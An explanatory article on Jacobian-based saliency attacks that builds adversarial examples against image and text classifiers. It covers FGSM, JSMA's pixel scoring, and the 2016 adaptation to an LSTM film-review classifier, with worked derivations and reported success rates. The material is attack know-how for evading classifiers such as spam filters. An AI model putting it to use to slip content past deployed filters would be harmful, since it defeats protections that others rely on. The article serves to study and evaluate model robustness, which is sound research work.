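# Jacobian-based saliency attacks on text classifiers

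## What is being attacked, and what does the attacker compute?

A Jacobian-based saliency attack on a text classifier uses the derivatives of a neural network to choose a few words whose replacement makes the network label the text differently. In an early example, from *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) changed the first word of the film review "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" to "Excellent", and the network's label changed from negative to positive. A person would find the altered sentence ungrammatical but would still read it as a complaint. The altered review is an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed so that a model gets it wrong while a person would still judge it as before. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term for images in *Intriguing properties of neural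 networks*, after finding that imperceptible changes could alter a network's prediction almost at will.

### From words to a label

A text classifier takes a text and returns one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative. Neural networks compute with numbers, so the words must first be converted to numbers. The 2016 film-review classifier used a dictionary that assigned an integer to each of 10,000 words common in reviews, and one more integer to represent every other word. The ten-word review above therefore becomes ten integers.

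The integers are only labels. Word 412 is no closer in meaning to word 413 than to word 9,000, and a network that did arithmetic on the integers themselves would treat it as if it were. The standard remedy, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, set out, has two steps. The integer first becomes a one-hot vector x, here a list of 10,001 numbers that are all 0 except for a single 1 at the word's own position. The model then multiplies this vector by a table of learned numbers, the embedding matrix E:

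e = Ex

Since x has only one 1, multiplying E by x picks out one column of E. That column is the word embedding, the vector of numbers that represents the word in the model. Each embedding in the film-review classifier had 128 numbers, so the ten-word review entered the rest of the network as a table of 10 × 128 = 1,280 numbers. Training adjusts the embeddings, and words with similar meanings and uses tend to end up with similar embeddings.

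A recurrent neural network reads such a table one word at a time, combining each embedding with a vector carried over from the words before it. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much earlier information it keeps, so a word near the start of a review can still affect the result at the end. The film-review classifier averaged an LSTM's outputs over all the words.

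The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Suppose the logits are 2.0 for negative and 0.5 for positive. The probabilities are then about 0.82 and 0.18, and the label is negative. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so an attacker who raises the positive logit above the negative one changes the label.

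Many newer classifiers use a transformer in place of the recurrent network. In a transformer, the vector at each position depends directly on the vectors at other positions. The vocabulary usually consists of tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. In *Evasion Attacks*, for instance, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a compact transformer called DistilBERT to separate spam text messages from legitimate ones. The steps are the same as with a recurrent network: index, embedding, network, logits, softmax, label.

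### What the attacker knows and wants

Jacobian-based saliency attacks target a trained classifier whose weights are fixed, and the attacker changes only the input. Security researchers call this evasion, as opposed to poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and weights and can compute its derivatives. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. The US standards institute NIST (2025) also includes the training data in its definition of white-box access, but computing derivatives doesn't require it. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the saliency-map attack on images, assumes only that the attacker has the structure and the trained weights, as anyone who downloads an open model does.

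White-box access is a strong assumption for a private system. According to NIST, the main reason to study it anyway is that it tests a model against the worst case. White-box methods can also help an attacker without access, because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input built to mislead one model also misleads another. The attacker can train a substitute model, use its derivatives to build adversarial examples, and try them on the real target.

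Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular label, the target class. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* that this distinction disappears when there are only two classes, because there is only one wrong label.

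### Derivatives and the Jacobian

A derivative measures how fast an output changes when one input changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. Papernot and colleagues illustrate this with a very small network that they trained to compute the logical function AND on two inputs between 0 and 1. Its output should be 1 when both inputs round to 1, and 0 otherwise. For the inputs (1, 0.37), the network gives 0.11, which rounds to the correct answer, 0. For (1, 0.43), it gives 0.95, although the correct answer is still 0 because 0.43 also rounds to 0. Changing the second input by 0.06 has therefore produced an adversarial example. The output rose by 0.84 over that change, an average slope of 14.

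The same network's derivative is small when either input is close to 0, so a similar nudge there barely changes the output. An attacker who can compute derivatives can therefore find where a small change will have a large effect before testing any changes.

A classifier has many inputs and several outputs, and so it has a whole table of such sensitivities. Mathematicians call this table the Jacobian; Papernot and colleagues call it the forward derivative. Its entry for input component i and output j is

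J(i, j) = ∂fⱼ / ∂xᵢ

where f is the function the network computes. For a 28-by-28-pixel picture of a handwritten digit, with ten possible labels, the table has 784 rows and 10 columns. Each entry is one number, which tells the attacker how strongly brightening a given pixel would raise or lower the output for a given digit.

Text adds a dimension. The natural unit is the word, but a word enters the network as 128 numbers, and each of these has its own derivative. So the entry for word i and class j is itself a vector of 128 numbers:

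J(i, j) = ( ∂fⱼ/∂eᵢ₁, ∂fⱼ/∂eᵢ₂, … , ∂fⱼ/∂eᵢ₁₂₈ )

The Jacobian for the ten-word review with its two classes is a three-dimensional array of 10 × 2 × 128 = 2,560 derivatives. For each word and class, it holds 128 derivatives, some positive and some negative, rather than a single figure for how much the word matters. The attacker needs a further rule to turn them into a ranking of words or a choice of replacement.

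The outputs f can be either the probabilities or the logits. Papernot and colleagues used logits in 2016, reasoning that the computation is more stable and that the largest logit gives the same label as the largest probability. The instability comes from the softmax. With two classes, the derivative of one probability equals p₁p₂ times the difference between the derivatives of the two logits. If the model gives its label a probability of 99.9%, p₁p₂ is about 0.001, so the derivatives of the probabilities are about a thousand times smaller than that difference, even though the logits may still respond strongly to the input.

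The attacker can compute the Jacobian with back-propagation, which is already used in training. Back-propagation applies the chain rule layer by layer to find how the model's error depends on its weights, and it can find how an output depends on the input in the same way. A recurrent network feeds its earlier state back into itself, so software first unrolls this loop into a chain with one copy of the network per word, and then applies the chain rule as usual.

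### The gradient of a loss

Many attacks never form the Jacobian. They differentiate a single number instead, the loss, which measures how badly the model's output fits a given label and which training tries to make small. For classifiers the usual loss is the cross-entropy, L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives to the correct label y. Its gradient with respect to an input component is a weighted sum across the columns of the logit Jacobian:

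∂L/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (pⱼ − 1[j = y]) · J(i, j)

The indicator 1[j = y] equals 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the weights depend only on the model's current probabilities and the label. The attacker gets one weighted combination of the columns rather than each column separately.

The loss gradient can hide how an input component affects individual logits. Suppose a news classifier gives an article probabilities of 0.7 for sport, 0.2 for business and 0.1 for politics, and sport is correct. The loss gradient then weights the derivatives of the three logits by −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If a component's derivatives are 0, 1 and −2, its loss gradient is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. An attacker looking only at the loss would pass over this component, but raising it increases the business logit and lowers the politics logit, which is useful to an attacker who wants the label "business".

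The full Jacobian lets an attacker treat each class separately and combine the columns by a chosen rule, as in the saliency-map attack. Papernot and colleagues describe methods based on the forward derivative as much more powerful than the earlier gradient methods. The arithmetic does not support their stronger claim, because an attacker can also write the loss for the target class, −log p_business. In the example its gradient is −1, so the component shows up after all. With two classes the full Jacobian adds little, since the loss gradient is then just a multiple of the difference between the two logit columns.

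The best-known attack built on the loss is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It answers a simple question: if no pixel may change by more than a small amount ε, which change raises the loss most? Near the original image x the loss is roughly a straight-line function of the pixels, so a change η adds about η · ∇ₓL to it. Each pixel's contribution is independent of the rest. The best choice is therefore to move every pixel by the full ε, upwards where its derivative is positive and downwards where it is negative:

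x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

In a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss for the target class t. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula for this case as x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t)).

The estimated rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. With n pixels and an average absolute derivative of m, the rise is εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues consider this the main reason invisible changes can have large effects. In their demonstration on a photograph of a panda, ε was 0.007, the size of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and the network classified the altered image as a gibbon. Random noise of the same size usually does little because the effects of its changes on the loss tend to cancel out, whereas the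 attack gives each change the same sign as its derivative, so the effects add up.

Hummel and colleagues recently reported the accuracy of a small digit classifier under FGSM. With pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the classifier labelled 98.63% of unaltered test images correctly, 60.20% after an attack with ε = 0.15, and 1.72% with ε = 0.30. Changes of that size are easy to see, but they still count as adversarial because the digits are almost pure black and white and people can read them through the speckle.

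### Pixels and words

An image altered by FGSM can still be saved as an ordinary image file once the attacker clips out-of-range values and rounds each value to the nearest brightness level. Applying the same formula to the embedding of "I" in the film review shifts each of its 128 numbers by ε. Almost certainly no word in the dictionary has the resulting vector as its embedding, so the attacker can't enter it into a classifier that accepts text.

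The central difficulty for this whole family of attacks is that an attacker can only replace a word with one of finitely many others, whereas a pixel can change by a small amount in either direction. The signs of the derivative can form any of 2¹²⁸ patterns (about 3 × 10³⁸), but the dictionary has only 10,000 other words, so few, if any, will lie in the direction the derivative indicates.

The straight-line estimate can also be badly wrong when the step is long. An attacker on images can make ε smaller until the estimate is accurate, but swapping one word for another means moving the full distance between their embeddings, which is fixed by training. In the AND network, extending the slope of 14 from 0.37 to 1 would predict a rise of almost 9 in an output that cannot exceed 1.

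The attacker uses derivatives to rank candidate replacements with little computation, then runs the classifier only on the promising ones. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10 × 10,000 = 100,000 ways to replace one word in a ten-word review, and a computer can try them all. But there are 4.5 billion ways to replace two words, and even more in real reviews, which are longer.

Edits that aren't guided by the model's derivatives may achieve little. Hummel and colleagues altered a handful of spam messages by writing "netw0rk" with a zero, adding spaces and appending a polite phrase, and their DistilBERT classifier never changed its answer from spam to legitimate. This is weak evidence about the safety of text classifiers, because the edits were fixed in advance rather than optimised against the model. The result also isn't directly comparable to the collapse on digits, where the attack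 changed every pixel according to its derivative.

Finally, Zhang and colleagues observe that altering individual pixels does not turn a cat into another animal, whereas deleting a negation can reverse the sentiment of a sentence. If the attacker replaces "wouldn't" with "would", the film review becomes "I would rent this one even on dollar rental night", and a classifier that now labels it positive is correct. The derivatives of the logits do not distinguish this change from the "Excellent" one, since both raise the positive score.

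## How does the saliency-map attack work on images?

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2015, changes a few pixels of an image by a large amount, whereas the fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by a small amount. Changing a few elements suits text better, because a reader is less likely to notice three altered words in a review than changes to every word.

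### The steps

The attacker chooses a target class t, a step size θ, and a maximum distortion, which is the largest share of pixels that may change. Each round then has four steps:

1. Compute the forward derivative of the network at the current image.
2. Use it to build the adversarial saliency map, which scores each pixel by how much changing it should help reach the target class.
3. Change the pixel with the highest score by θ.
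4. Run the network on the altered image. Stop if the label is now t or the image has reached the maximum distortion, and otherwise return to step 1.

The attacker recomputes the derivatives in every round because they describe the network only near the current image. The search is greedy, meaning that it makes whichever change looks best at the moment and never undoes it.

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits and set θ to 1, the full range from black to white. A chosen pixel therefore turns fully white, whatever its original brightness, and the attack does not select it again. They had found that smaller steps required changing more pixels.

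### Scoring the pixels

For pixel i, let a be the derivative of the target class's output, and let b be the sum of the derivatives of all the other outputs:

aᵢ = J(i, t)

bᵢ = Σ_{j≠t} J(i, j)

The map for pixels to brighten is then

S⁺(i) = 0 if aᵢ < 0 or bᵢ > 0

S⁺(i) = aᵢ · |bᵢ| otherwise

The first condition rejects a pixel if brightening it would lower the target's output. The second rejects it if brightening it would raise the other outputs, taken together. Darkening a pixel has the opposite effect on every output, so the map for pixels to darken reverses both conditions:

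S⁻(i) = 0 if aᵢ > 0 or bᵢ < 0

S⁻(i) = |aᵢ| · bᵢ otherwise

Because the score is a product, a pixel that strongly raises the target can still score low if it barely lowers the other classes. A pixel with a = 10 and b = −0.01 scores only 0.1, while one with a = 1 and b = −1 scores 1. Papernot and colleagues describe the score more loosely, writing that a high score marks a pixel that raises the target, lowers the other classes significantly, or both.

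The conditions are so strict that very few single pixels meet them. Papernot and colleagues give an example with two pixels. The first has a target derivative of 5 and an other-class sum of 0.1, so it fails the second condition by a hair. The second pixel has a target derivative of −0.5 and an other-class sum of −6, and it fails the first condition. Together, however, they have a target derivative of 4.5 and an other-class sum of −5.9, which meets both conditions and gives a score of 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55. The version of JSMA that they used in their experiments therefore looks for the best pair (p, q) in each round, the one that maximises

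(a_p + a_q) · |b_p + b_q|, provided that a_p + a_q > 0 and b_p + b_q < 0

A 784-pixel image of a digit has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and Papernot and colleagues could still produce each adversarial example in less than a second. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pixels. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017), a survey of attacks and defences, describes JSMA as very slow. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner estimate that each round would take about 2³⁶ operations on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. They could not run the attack on images of that size, and they report that its success falls off dramatically without the search over pairs.

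### Logits or probabilities

The choice between probabilities and logits changes what the map measures.

Probabilities always add up to 1. If brightening a pixel raises the target's probability, the other probabilities must fall by the same total amount:

Σ_{j≠t} ∂pⱼ/∂xᵢ = −∂p_t/∂xᵢ

So b is always exactly −a. The second condition adds nothing to the first, and the score of any pixel that passes is just the square of its target derivative:

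S⁺(i) = (∂p_t/∂xᵢ)²

When the attacker uses probabilities, a pixel cannot have a derivative of 5 and an other-class sum of 0.1. The best pair always consists of the two pixels with the largest derivatives, so the attacker doesn't need to search over pairs and can avoid the heavy computation that Carlini and Wagner ran into on ImageNet.

When JSMA uses probabilities, the attacker doesn't need the full Jacobian. The derivative of p_t equals p_t times the derivative of log p_t, so the gradient of the target loss, −log p_t, ranks the pixels in the same order. JSMA then amounts to following the loss gradient one or two pixels at a time.

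Because logits have no fixed sum, changing a pixel can raise all ten at once, or raise the target's and leave the others unchanged, so a and b carry separate information. Papernot and colleagues used logits in the digit experiments, as they later did on text, to keep the softmax from distorting the derivatives.

The logit map has its own weakness because it gives all the other classes equal weight. Carlini and Wagner describe a pixel that would raise the target's logit by 10 and the logit of the least likely class by 15. If the unlikely class starts with a logit of −100, its probability stays practically zero, so the change almost entirely benefits the attacker. JSMA still rejects the pixel because the summed effect on the other classes' logits is positive.

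The map can also accept a pixel that does harm. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, start from the derivative of the log of the target's probability:

∂ log p_t/∂xᵢ = (1 − p_t) · ∂z_t/∂xᵢ − Σ_{k≠t} p_k · ∂z_k/∂xᵢ

JSMA's conditions on the logits do not guarantee that the target's probability rises. Suppose the current label has a probability of 0.9, the target 0.05 and a third class 0.05, and brightening a pixel changes their logits at rates of 2, 1 and −4. The target's rate is a = 1 and the other classes' rates sum to b = 2 − 4 = −2, so the pixel passes with a score of 2. But the target's probability changes at a rate proportional to 0.95 × 1 − (0.9 × 2 − 0.05 × 4) = −0.65. It falls because the pixel raises the leading class's logit faster than the target's.

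Combey and colleagues' remedy, weighted JSMA, multiplies the derivative of each non-target class by that class's probability before adding them up. In the example, b becomes 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6, so the map rejects the pixel.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether the original attack works better with logits or probabilities. Carlini and Wagner tried every wrong class as the target and kept the easiest. On digits, they needed an average of 20 changes with logits and 17 with probabilities. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they needed 20 with logits and 25 with probabilities. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, also kept the easiest target, but needed far fewer changes with probabilities on both datasets. On digits, they needed 18 with probabilities and 52 with logits, and on CIFAR-10, 16 with probabilities and 42 with logits.

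The attack almost always fails against defensive distillation, an early defence, if it uses probabilities. The defender trains a second network on the first network's probabilities, dividing all the logits by a large number T during training. The finished network runs without this division, so its logits are about T times larger than usual. The softmax then puts almost all the probability on one class, and its derivatives become so small that the computer rounds them to zero. With T = 100 on the digits, Wiyatno and Xu's attack succeeded on 0.1% of images when it used probabilities and on 100% when it used logits.

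Carlini and Wagner report that both versions fail on distilled networks, and they suggest that larger logits magnify the equal-weight problem. But multiplying every logit by 100 also multiplies every a and b by 100, which doesn't change their signs or the ranking of the pixels. So if the logit version did fail on their networks, distillation must have changed something besides the size of the logits.

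### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues attacked a version of LeNet, an early network for reading digits, using images from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. They tried to make the network misread each of 30,000 images as each of the other nine digits, which made 270,000 attempts. They let the attack change at most 14.5% of an image's pixels, which allowed 56 rounds of two pixels each.

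The attack reached the target class in 97.10% of attempts. In successful examples, it altered 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784. Darkening pixels worked less well, with 64.7% success in a smaller test of 9,000 attempts. Papernot and colleagues say this is because removing pixels takes away information the network needs to recognise any digit.

The digits 1 and 7 were the hardest to imitate, much harder than 0, 8 and 9, which were the easiest. One would expect this from an attack that can only add white, since a 1 or a 7 has so few strokes.

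The 97% figure also depends on the network. Combey and colleagues ran the original JSMA code against a LeNet with a training accuracy of 99.98%, and the attack succeeded in only 87% of attempts on test images. Against a second network, with a training accuracy of 99.34%, it succeeded in 96.7%. The network in the original experiment had a training accuracy of 98.93%, so the 87% result doesn't contradict the original 97%.

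Adding adversarial examples to the training data gave limited protection. When Combey and colleagues retrained their more accurate network with 20,000 extra images made by JSMA, the attack's success rate on test images fell from 87% to 78%. The average successful example needed 54 altered pixels, up from 45.

Papernot and colleagues also tested whether people still read the altered digits correctly. They asked 349 participants recruited online whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one. The participants correctly classified 95.3% of unaltered images, about 90% of images with less than 14.29% of their pixels altered, and 71% of images above that threshold. The threshold corresponds to 112 pixels, the most that 56 rounds of the attack can change, so nearly all the successful examples were in the more readable group.

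The study by Papernot and colleagues supports the claim that most altered digits remain legible, with a few more misreadings than before. It doesn't support their conclusion that people cannot perceive the alterations, because they asked only what digit an image showed and never whether someone had tampered with it. Thirty-two white pixels scattered over a black background are easy to see.

JSMA also changes more pixels than necessary. With a randomly chosen target, Carlini and Wagner's few-pixel attack changed 16 pixels of a digit on average, while JSMA changed 56 using logits and 45 using probabilities. Their attack first finds an adversarial example in which any pixel may change, then repeatedly restores the pixel that contributes least, and stops when it can no longer reach the target. It estimates a pixel's contribution by multiplying the derivative by the amount the pixel has changed.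 Combey and colleagues found this kind of attack far slower. Producing nine examples from one CIFAR-10 image took about an hour and a half, compared with 100 seconds for their improved versions of JSMA.

### Later versions

JSMA's map doesn't account for how much a pixel can still change. A black pixel can brighten by 1, but one already at 0.9 can brighten by only 0.1, and the map gives both the same score if their derivatives are equal. Combey and colleagues' second variant, Taylor JSMA, multiplies each derivative by the amount the pixel can still change, which gives a first-order estimate of that change's effect. On the network where JSMA succeeded in 87% of attempts, weighted JSMA succeeded in 97% and Taylor JSMA in 98.7%, and Taylor JSMA altered about nine fewer pixels per example.

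Wiyatno and Xu removed the need to choose a target. Their non-targeted JSMA applies the maps to the correct class y and swaps their roles, so the attacker brightens the pixels that S⁻ selects for y. Brightening these pixels lowers y's output and raises the other classes' outputs. The attack stops once the classifier outputs any label other than y. In each round, their maximal JSMA scores every pair of pixels for every class, for both brightening and darkening, and makes the highest-scoring change.

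On digits, using probabilities, the maximal attack changed an average of 14.1 pixels, the original 17.9, and the non-targeted attack 18.8. On CIFAR-10, the original did best with 15.5 changes, compared with 18.6 for the non-targeted attack and 19.1 for the maximal attack. The comparison favors the original because its figures come from trying every wrong class and keeping the quickest, while the other two need only one run. The maximal attack's flexibility makes it slower than the non-targeted attack. On traffic signs, Combey and colleagues found that it took twice as long but succeeded on 98% of images, compared with 91% for the non-targeted attack.

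*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) examines which parts of an attack make it effective. The researchers split eight known attacks into interchangeable components, such as the loss function, the saliency map, the rule limiting the size of the changes, and the method of taking steps. They recombined these into 576 attacks, 192 of which were designed to change few features. All the attacks were untargeted, so the researchers had to adapt JSMA's saliency map to use the correct class instead of a target class.

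On digits, JSMA came about 30th among the 192. It had to alter 17% of the pixels to push the network's accuracy below 1%, compared with 10% for the best combination. Sheatsley and colleagues attribute this to the saliency map. Almost every attack improved when they replaced JSMA's map with one from DeepFool, an attack that moves an input toward the nearest boundary between classes, or when they used no map. This ranking depends on the 1% cut-off. When they judged attacks over the whole range of distortions, they concluded that JSMA's map was likely to beat DeepFool's for few-pixel attacks on digits.

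A more basic weakness is that JSMA keeps every change without checking that it helped. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports that, midway through an attack, derivatives poorly predict the effect of changing one more pixel by the full amount. The correlation between predicted and true effects was −0.09 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine networks from the RobustBench collection. The derivative's sign, which indicates whether to brighten or darken a pixel, was more useful than its size.

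That paper's attack uses derivatives to suggest changes, then runs the network and keeps only the changes that bring it closer to an error. When the attack kept every suggestion, as JSMA does, the share of images that withstood it rose by 9 to 29 percentage points. Checking the suggestions matters for text too, where every replacement is a large step.

### Assumptions that text breaks

Each pixel in a grey image is a single number with one derivative per class, so an attacker can use the saliency map to compare pixels directly. The attacker can only raise or lower a pixel's value, and there is one map for each direction. A word's embedding has 128 numbers, so the word has 128 derivatives per class. These may indicate that some numbers should increase and others decrease, but the attacker cannot change them separately because choosing a word sets all 128.

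Brightness also varies almost continuously. Carlini and Wagner's attack treats it as a real number and rounds each pixel to one of 256 levels at the end. If the rounding spoils an adversarial example, the attack adjusts one pixel at a time until the example works again, and in their experiments this repair never failed. JSMA with θ = 1 avoids rounding, since fully white is always a valid brightness, but no fixed θ is guaranteed to produce a valid word embedding.

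On images the attacker can also choose the size of the step. When Wiyatno and Xu changed pixels by 0.1 at a time and by no more than 0.5 in total, the maximal attack altered 31.5 pixels per digit, up from 14.9 with full steps. But the distance between the original and altered images, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, fell from 3.04 to 1.71. An attacker can therefore make many faint changes instead of a few conspicuous ones. On text the attacker can only swap one word in the vocabulary for another, so after picking a word to change, the attacker still needs a rule for choosing its replacement. Papernot and colleagues added such a rule when they applied the attack to word embeddings in 2016.

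## How was the attack first carried over to text?

In 2015, Papernot and colleagues limited the saliency-map attack to feedforward networks, which have no loops, and noted that recurrent networks would need an adapted forward derivative. The following year, they made that adaptation and used it to attack the film-review classifier. Handling the loops was easier than dealing with the fact that a review can contain only words from the dictionary. They therefore replaced a word with the dictionary word whose embedding lay in most nearly the right direction from the original, comparing only the sign of each coordinate.

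### Differentiating through the loop

In the simple recurrent network that Papernot and colleagues use to explain the method, the hidden state h (the value carried over from step to step) and the output y at step t are

hₜ = tanh(w_in · xₜ + w · hₜ₋₁ + b_h)

yₜ = w_out · hₜ + b_y

The weights w_in, w and w_out are the same at every step, and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Unfolding, or unrolling, the loop means replacing hₜ₋₁ with its own formula, then hₜ₋₂ with its formula, and so on back to the first step. For three steps, with the biases and the starting state set to zero, the result is

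y₃ = w_out · tanh(w_in · x₃ + w · tanh(w_in · x₂ + w · tanh(w_in · x₁)))

This is an ordinary nested function. The slope of tanh at step t is 1 − hₜ², so the chain rule gives

∂y₃/∂x₁ = w_out · (1 − h₃²) · w · (1 − h₂²) · w · (1 − h₁²) · w_in

With w_in = 1, w = 0.5, w_out = 2 and inputs 1, 0, 0, the states are 0.76, 0.36 and 0.18, and the derivative of the output with respect to x₁ is 0.18. The derivative with respect to the last input, x₃, is 1.94, about eleven times as large, because it contains no factors of w.

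Unfolding was already an old technique, and Papernot and colleagues cite work on it from 1988 and 1989. They point out that the fast gradient sign method also works on recurrent networks as long as the inputs are continuous.

The choice of network matters because the factor w is repeated at every step. If w is below 1, the influence of early words fades with each step, and a simple network might hardly respond to the start of a 71-word review. Deep Learning Tutorials' *LSTM Networks for Sentiment Analysis* explains that an LSTM avoids this because its memory cell connects to itself with a weight of 1, so the state can pass from step to step unchanged. Engineers introduced this connection to make training work, but it also preserves the derivatives an attacker needs.

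The tutorial's network has the same layers as the one in the 2016 attack and classifies reviews from the same collection. Because the network averages the LSTM's states over all n words before computing the logits, the Jacobian entry for word i is the following, where vⱼ is the vector of weights for class j:

J(i, j) = (1/n) · Σ_{k≥i} vⱼ · ∂hₖ/∂eᵢ

The sum starts at k = i because a word cannot affect the states before it. In a ten-word review, the first word influences all ten states in the average and the last word influences only one.

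### The algorithm

The attacker starts with the classifier f, a review x and the dictionary D. The printed algorithm has eight lines, which amount to the following steps:

1. Record the label y that the classifier gives the review.
2. Make a working copy of the review, x*.
3. As long as the classifier still labels x* as y, repeat steps 4 to 6.
4. Select a word i in x*.
5. Find the dictionary word whose embedding z makes the signs of x*[i] − z agree best with the signs of the Jacobian entry for word i and class y.
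6. Put that word in position i.
7. Once the label has changed, return x*.

Step 5 contains the new idea. Papernot and colleagues print it as

w = ‖ arg min_{z∈D} sgn(x*[i] − z) − sgn(J(x)[i, y]) ‖

where sgn replaces each number in a vector by +1, −1 or 0, and arg min means the z that makes the following expression smallest. The norm bars, which measure a vector's length, are in the wrong place. As printed, the attacker would have to find the smallest of many vectors, which has no clear meaning, and then take the length of the answer, which would give a number instead of a word. The bars belong inside:

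w = arg min_{z∈D} ‖ sgn(x*[i] − z) − sgn(J(x)[i, y]) ‖

Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks*, print the rule in this corrected form.

A programmer reproducing the attack would still have to fill several gaps. The most important is that step 4 gives no rule for selecting the word. Papernot and colleagues write only that they apply the step repeatedly to the words of the sequence. Rosenberg and colleagues interpret this as going through the review word by word. The published example, in which the first word changes, fits that reading, but a random choice would also pick the first of the ten words one time in ten. The order affects how many words the attacker has to change, and later attacks rank the words by their derivatives.

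The algorithm also takes the Jacobian at the original review x, not at the altered copy x*, whereas the image attack recomputes it after every change. If the formula is meant literally, the attacker needs to compute the Jacobian only once, and the best replacement for each position is fixed before the first edit, provided that no position changes twice. After eight replacements, however, the derivatives are out of date, because they were computed for the original review. But x may be a misprint for x*, since the same line also has misplaced bars.

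Finally, the loop has no limit. The image attack stops when it reaches the maximum distortion, but the text attack stops only when the label changes. It can therefore replace most of a review, or loop forever if no replacement works.

The paper is also inconsistent about which outputs to differentiate. The main text refers to the output of the pooling layer, which computes the average, while a footnote specifies the logits. Only the logits fit the formula, because the average has one component per LSTM unit, and these components don't correspond to classes.

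### Which way the word moves

Let d = z − x be the displacement, the vector from the original word's embedding to the replacement's. The first-order estimate of the change in the current class's logit is the sum over all the coordinates:

Δf_y ≈ Σₖ Jₖ · dₖ

The attacker wants this sum to be negative. Step 5 compares the signs of J with those of x − z, which is −d. Where the signs agree, Jₖ and dₖ have opposite signs, so their product is negative and helps to lower the logit.

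For example, suppose J = (2, −1, 0.5), the original word is at x = (0.3, 0.1, −0.2) and a candidate is at z = (0.1, 0.4, −0.5). Then x − z = (0.2, −0.3, 0.3), which matches J in sign in every coordinate. The displacement z − x is (−0.2, 0.3, −0.3), and the estimated change is −0.4 − 0.3 − 0.15 = −0.85.

The formula is therefore correct, but the explanation next to it can be read the opposite way. Papernot and colleagues write that the sign of the Jacobian gives the direction in which to change each coordinate to make the current class less probable, but moving a coordinate in that direction raises the current class's logit. They also describe the comparison as involving the difference between the new word and the original, which most readers would write as z − x. Someone who programmed the attack from that description would insert words that make the classifier more certain of its existing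 label. Their published example agrees with the formula, since the attack put the word "Excellent" into a review that the network had labelled negative. Rosenberg and colleagues repeat the misleading sentence, although their formula has the correct signs.

### What the signs leave out

Sign matching counts how many coordinates agree and ignores how much each one matters. Suppose J = (10, 0.1, 0.1) and the first of two candidates has a displacement of (0.5, −0.5, −0.5), which moves the right way in two of the three coordinates. The second has a displacement of (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which moves the right way in only one. An attacker using step 5 picks the first, even though its estimated effect is 5 − 0.05 − 0.05 = +4.9, which strengthens the current label. The second has an estimated effect of −4.9, which would weaken the label.

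Using only the signs loses no useful information in the fast gradient sign method, because every pixel moves by the same amount ε, but a replacement word moves each coordinate by a different amount.

Some disagreement is unavoidable with 128 coordinates. As an illustration, suppose each sign of each candidate's displacement were random, like a coin toss. A typical word would then agree with the Jacobian on 64 coordinates, with a standard deviation of √128/2 ≈ 5.7. The best of 10,000 draws from such a distribution usually lies about 3.85 standard deviations above the average, which gives

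64 + 3.85 × 5.7 ≈ 86

So the best word in the dictionary would move 86 coordinates the right way and 42 the wrong way. If the sizes of the derivatives and displacements were unrelated to the agreement, the net effect would be (86 − 42)/128, or about a third of what a perfect match of the same size would achieve. Expanding the dictionary to 100,000 words would give a best word that is only slightly better, since the number it moves the right way would rise only to about 89.

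Real embeddings aren't random. The film-review network was trained only to tell praise from complaint, and that training may well have arranged its embeddings largely by sentiment. If so, strongly positive words would share many signs, and the best of them could match the Jacobian's signs in many more than 86 of the 128 dimensions. That would help explain why the attack worked with such a crude rule.

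The coin-toss example exposes another gap in step 5. The dictionary D contains the word being replaced. For that word x − z is zero, so every sign is 0 and differs from the Jacobian's by 1. With the Euclidean norm, its distance is √128 ≈ 11.3, while a candidate with 42 disagreements has a distance of 2√42 ≈ 13.0. The attacker would replace the word with itself, and the loop would never end. A new word would be chosen only if it agreed on more than 96 of the 128 coordinates. Adding up the absolute differences instead gives 128 for the original word and 84 for the candidate, so the attacker would choose the candidate. Papernot and colleagues don't specify the norm, so they must have used a suitable one, excluded the current word, or had candidates that matched far better than chance.

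### One column instead of a saliency map

Although the attack grew out of JSMA, it uses no saliency map. It never scores the words of the review against one another, and it uses only the Jacobian's column for the current class. Papernot and colleagues justify this on the grounds that, with only two classes, reducing the probability of one raises the probability of the other.

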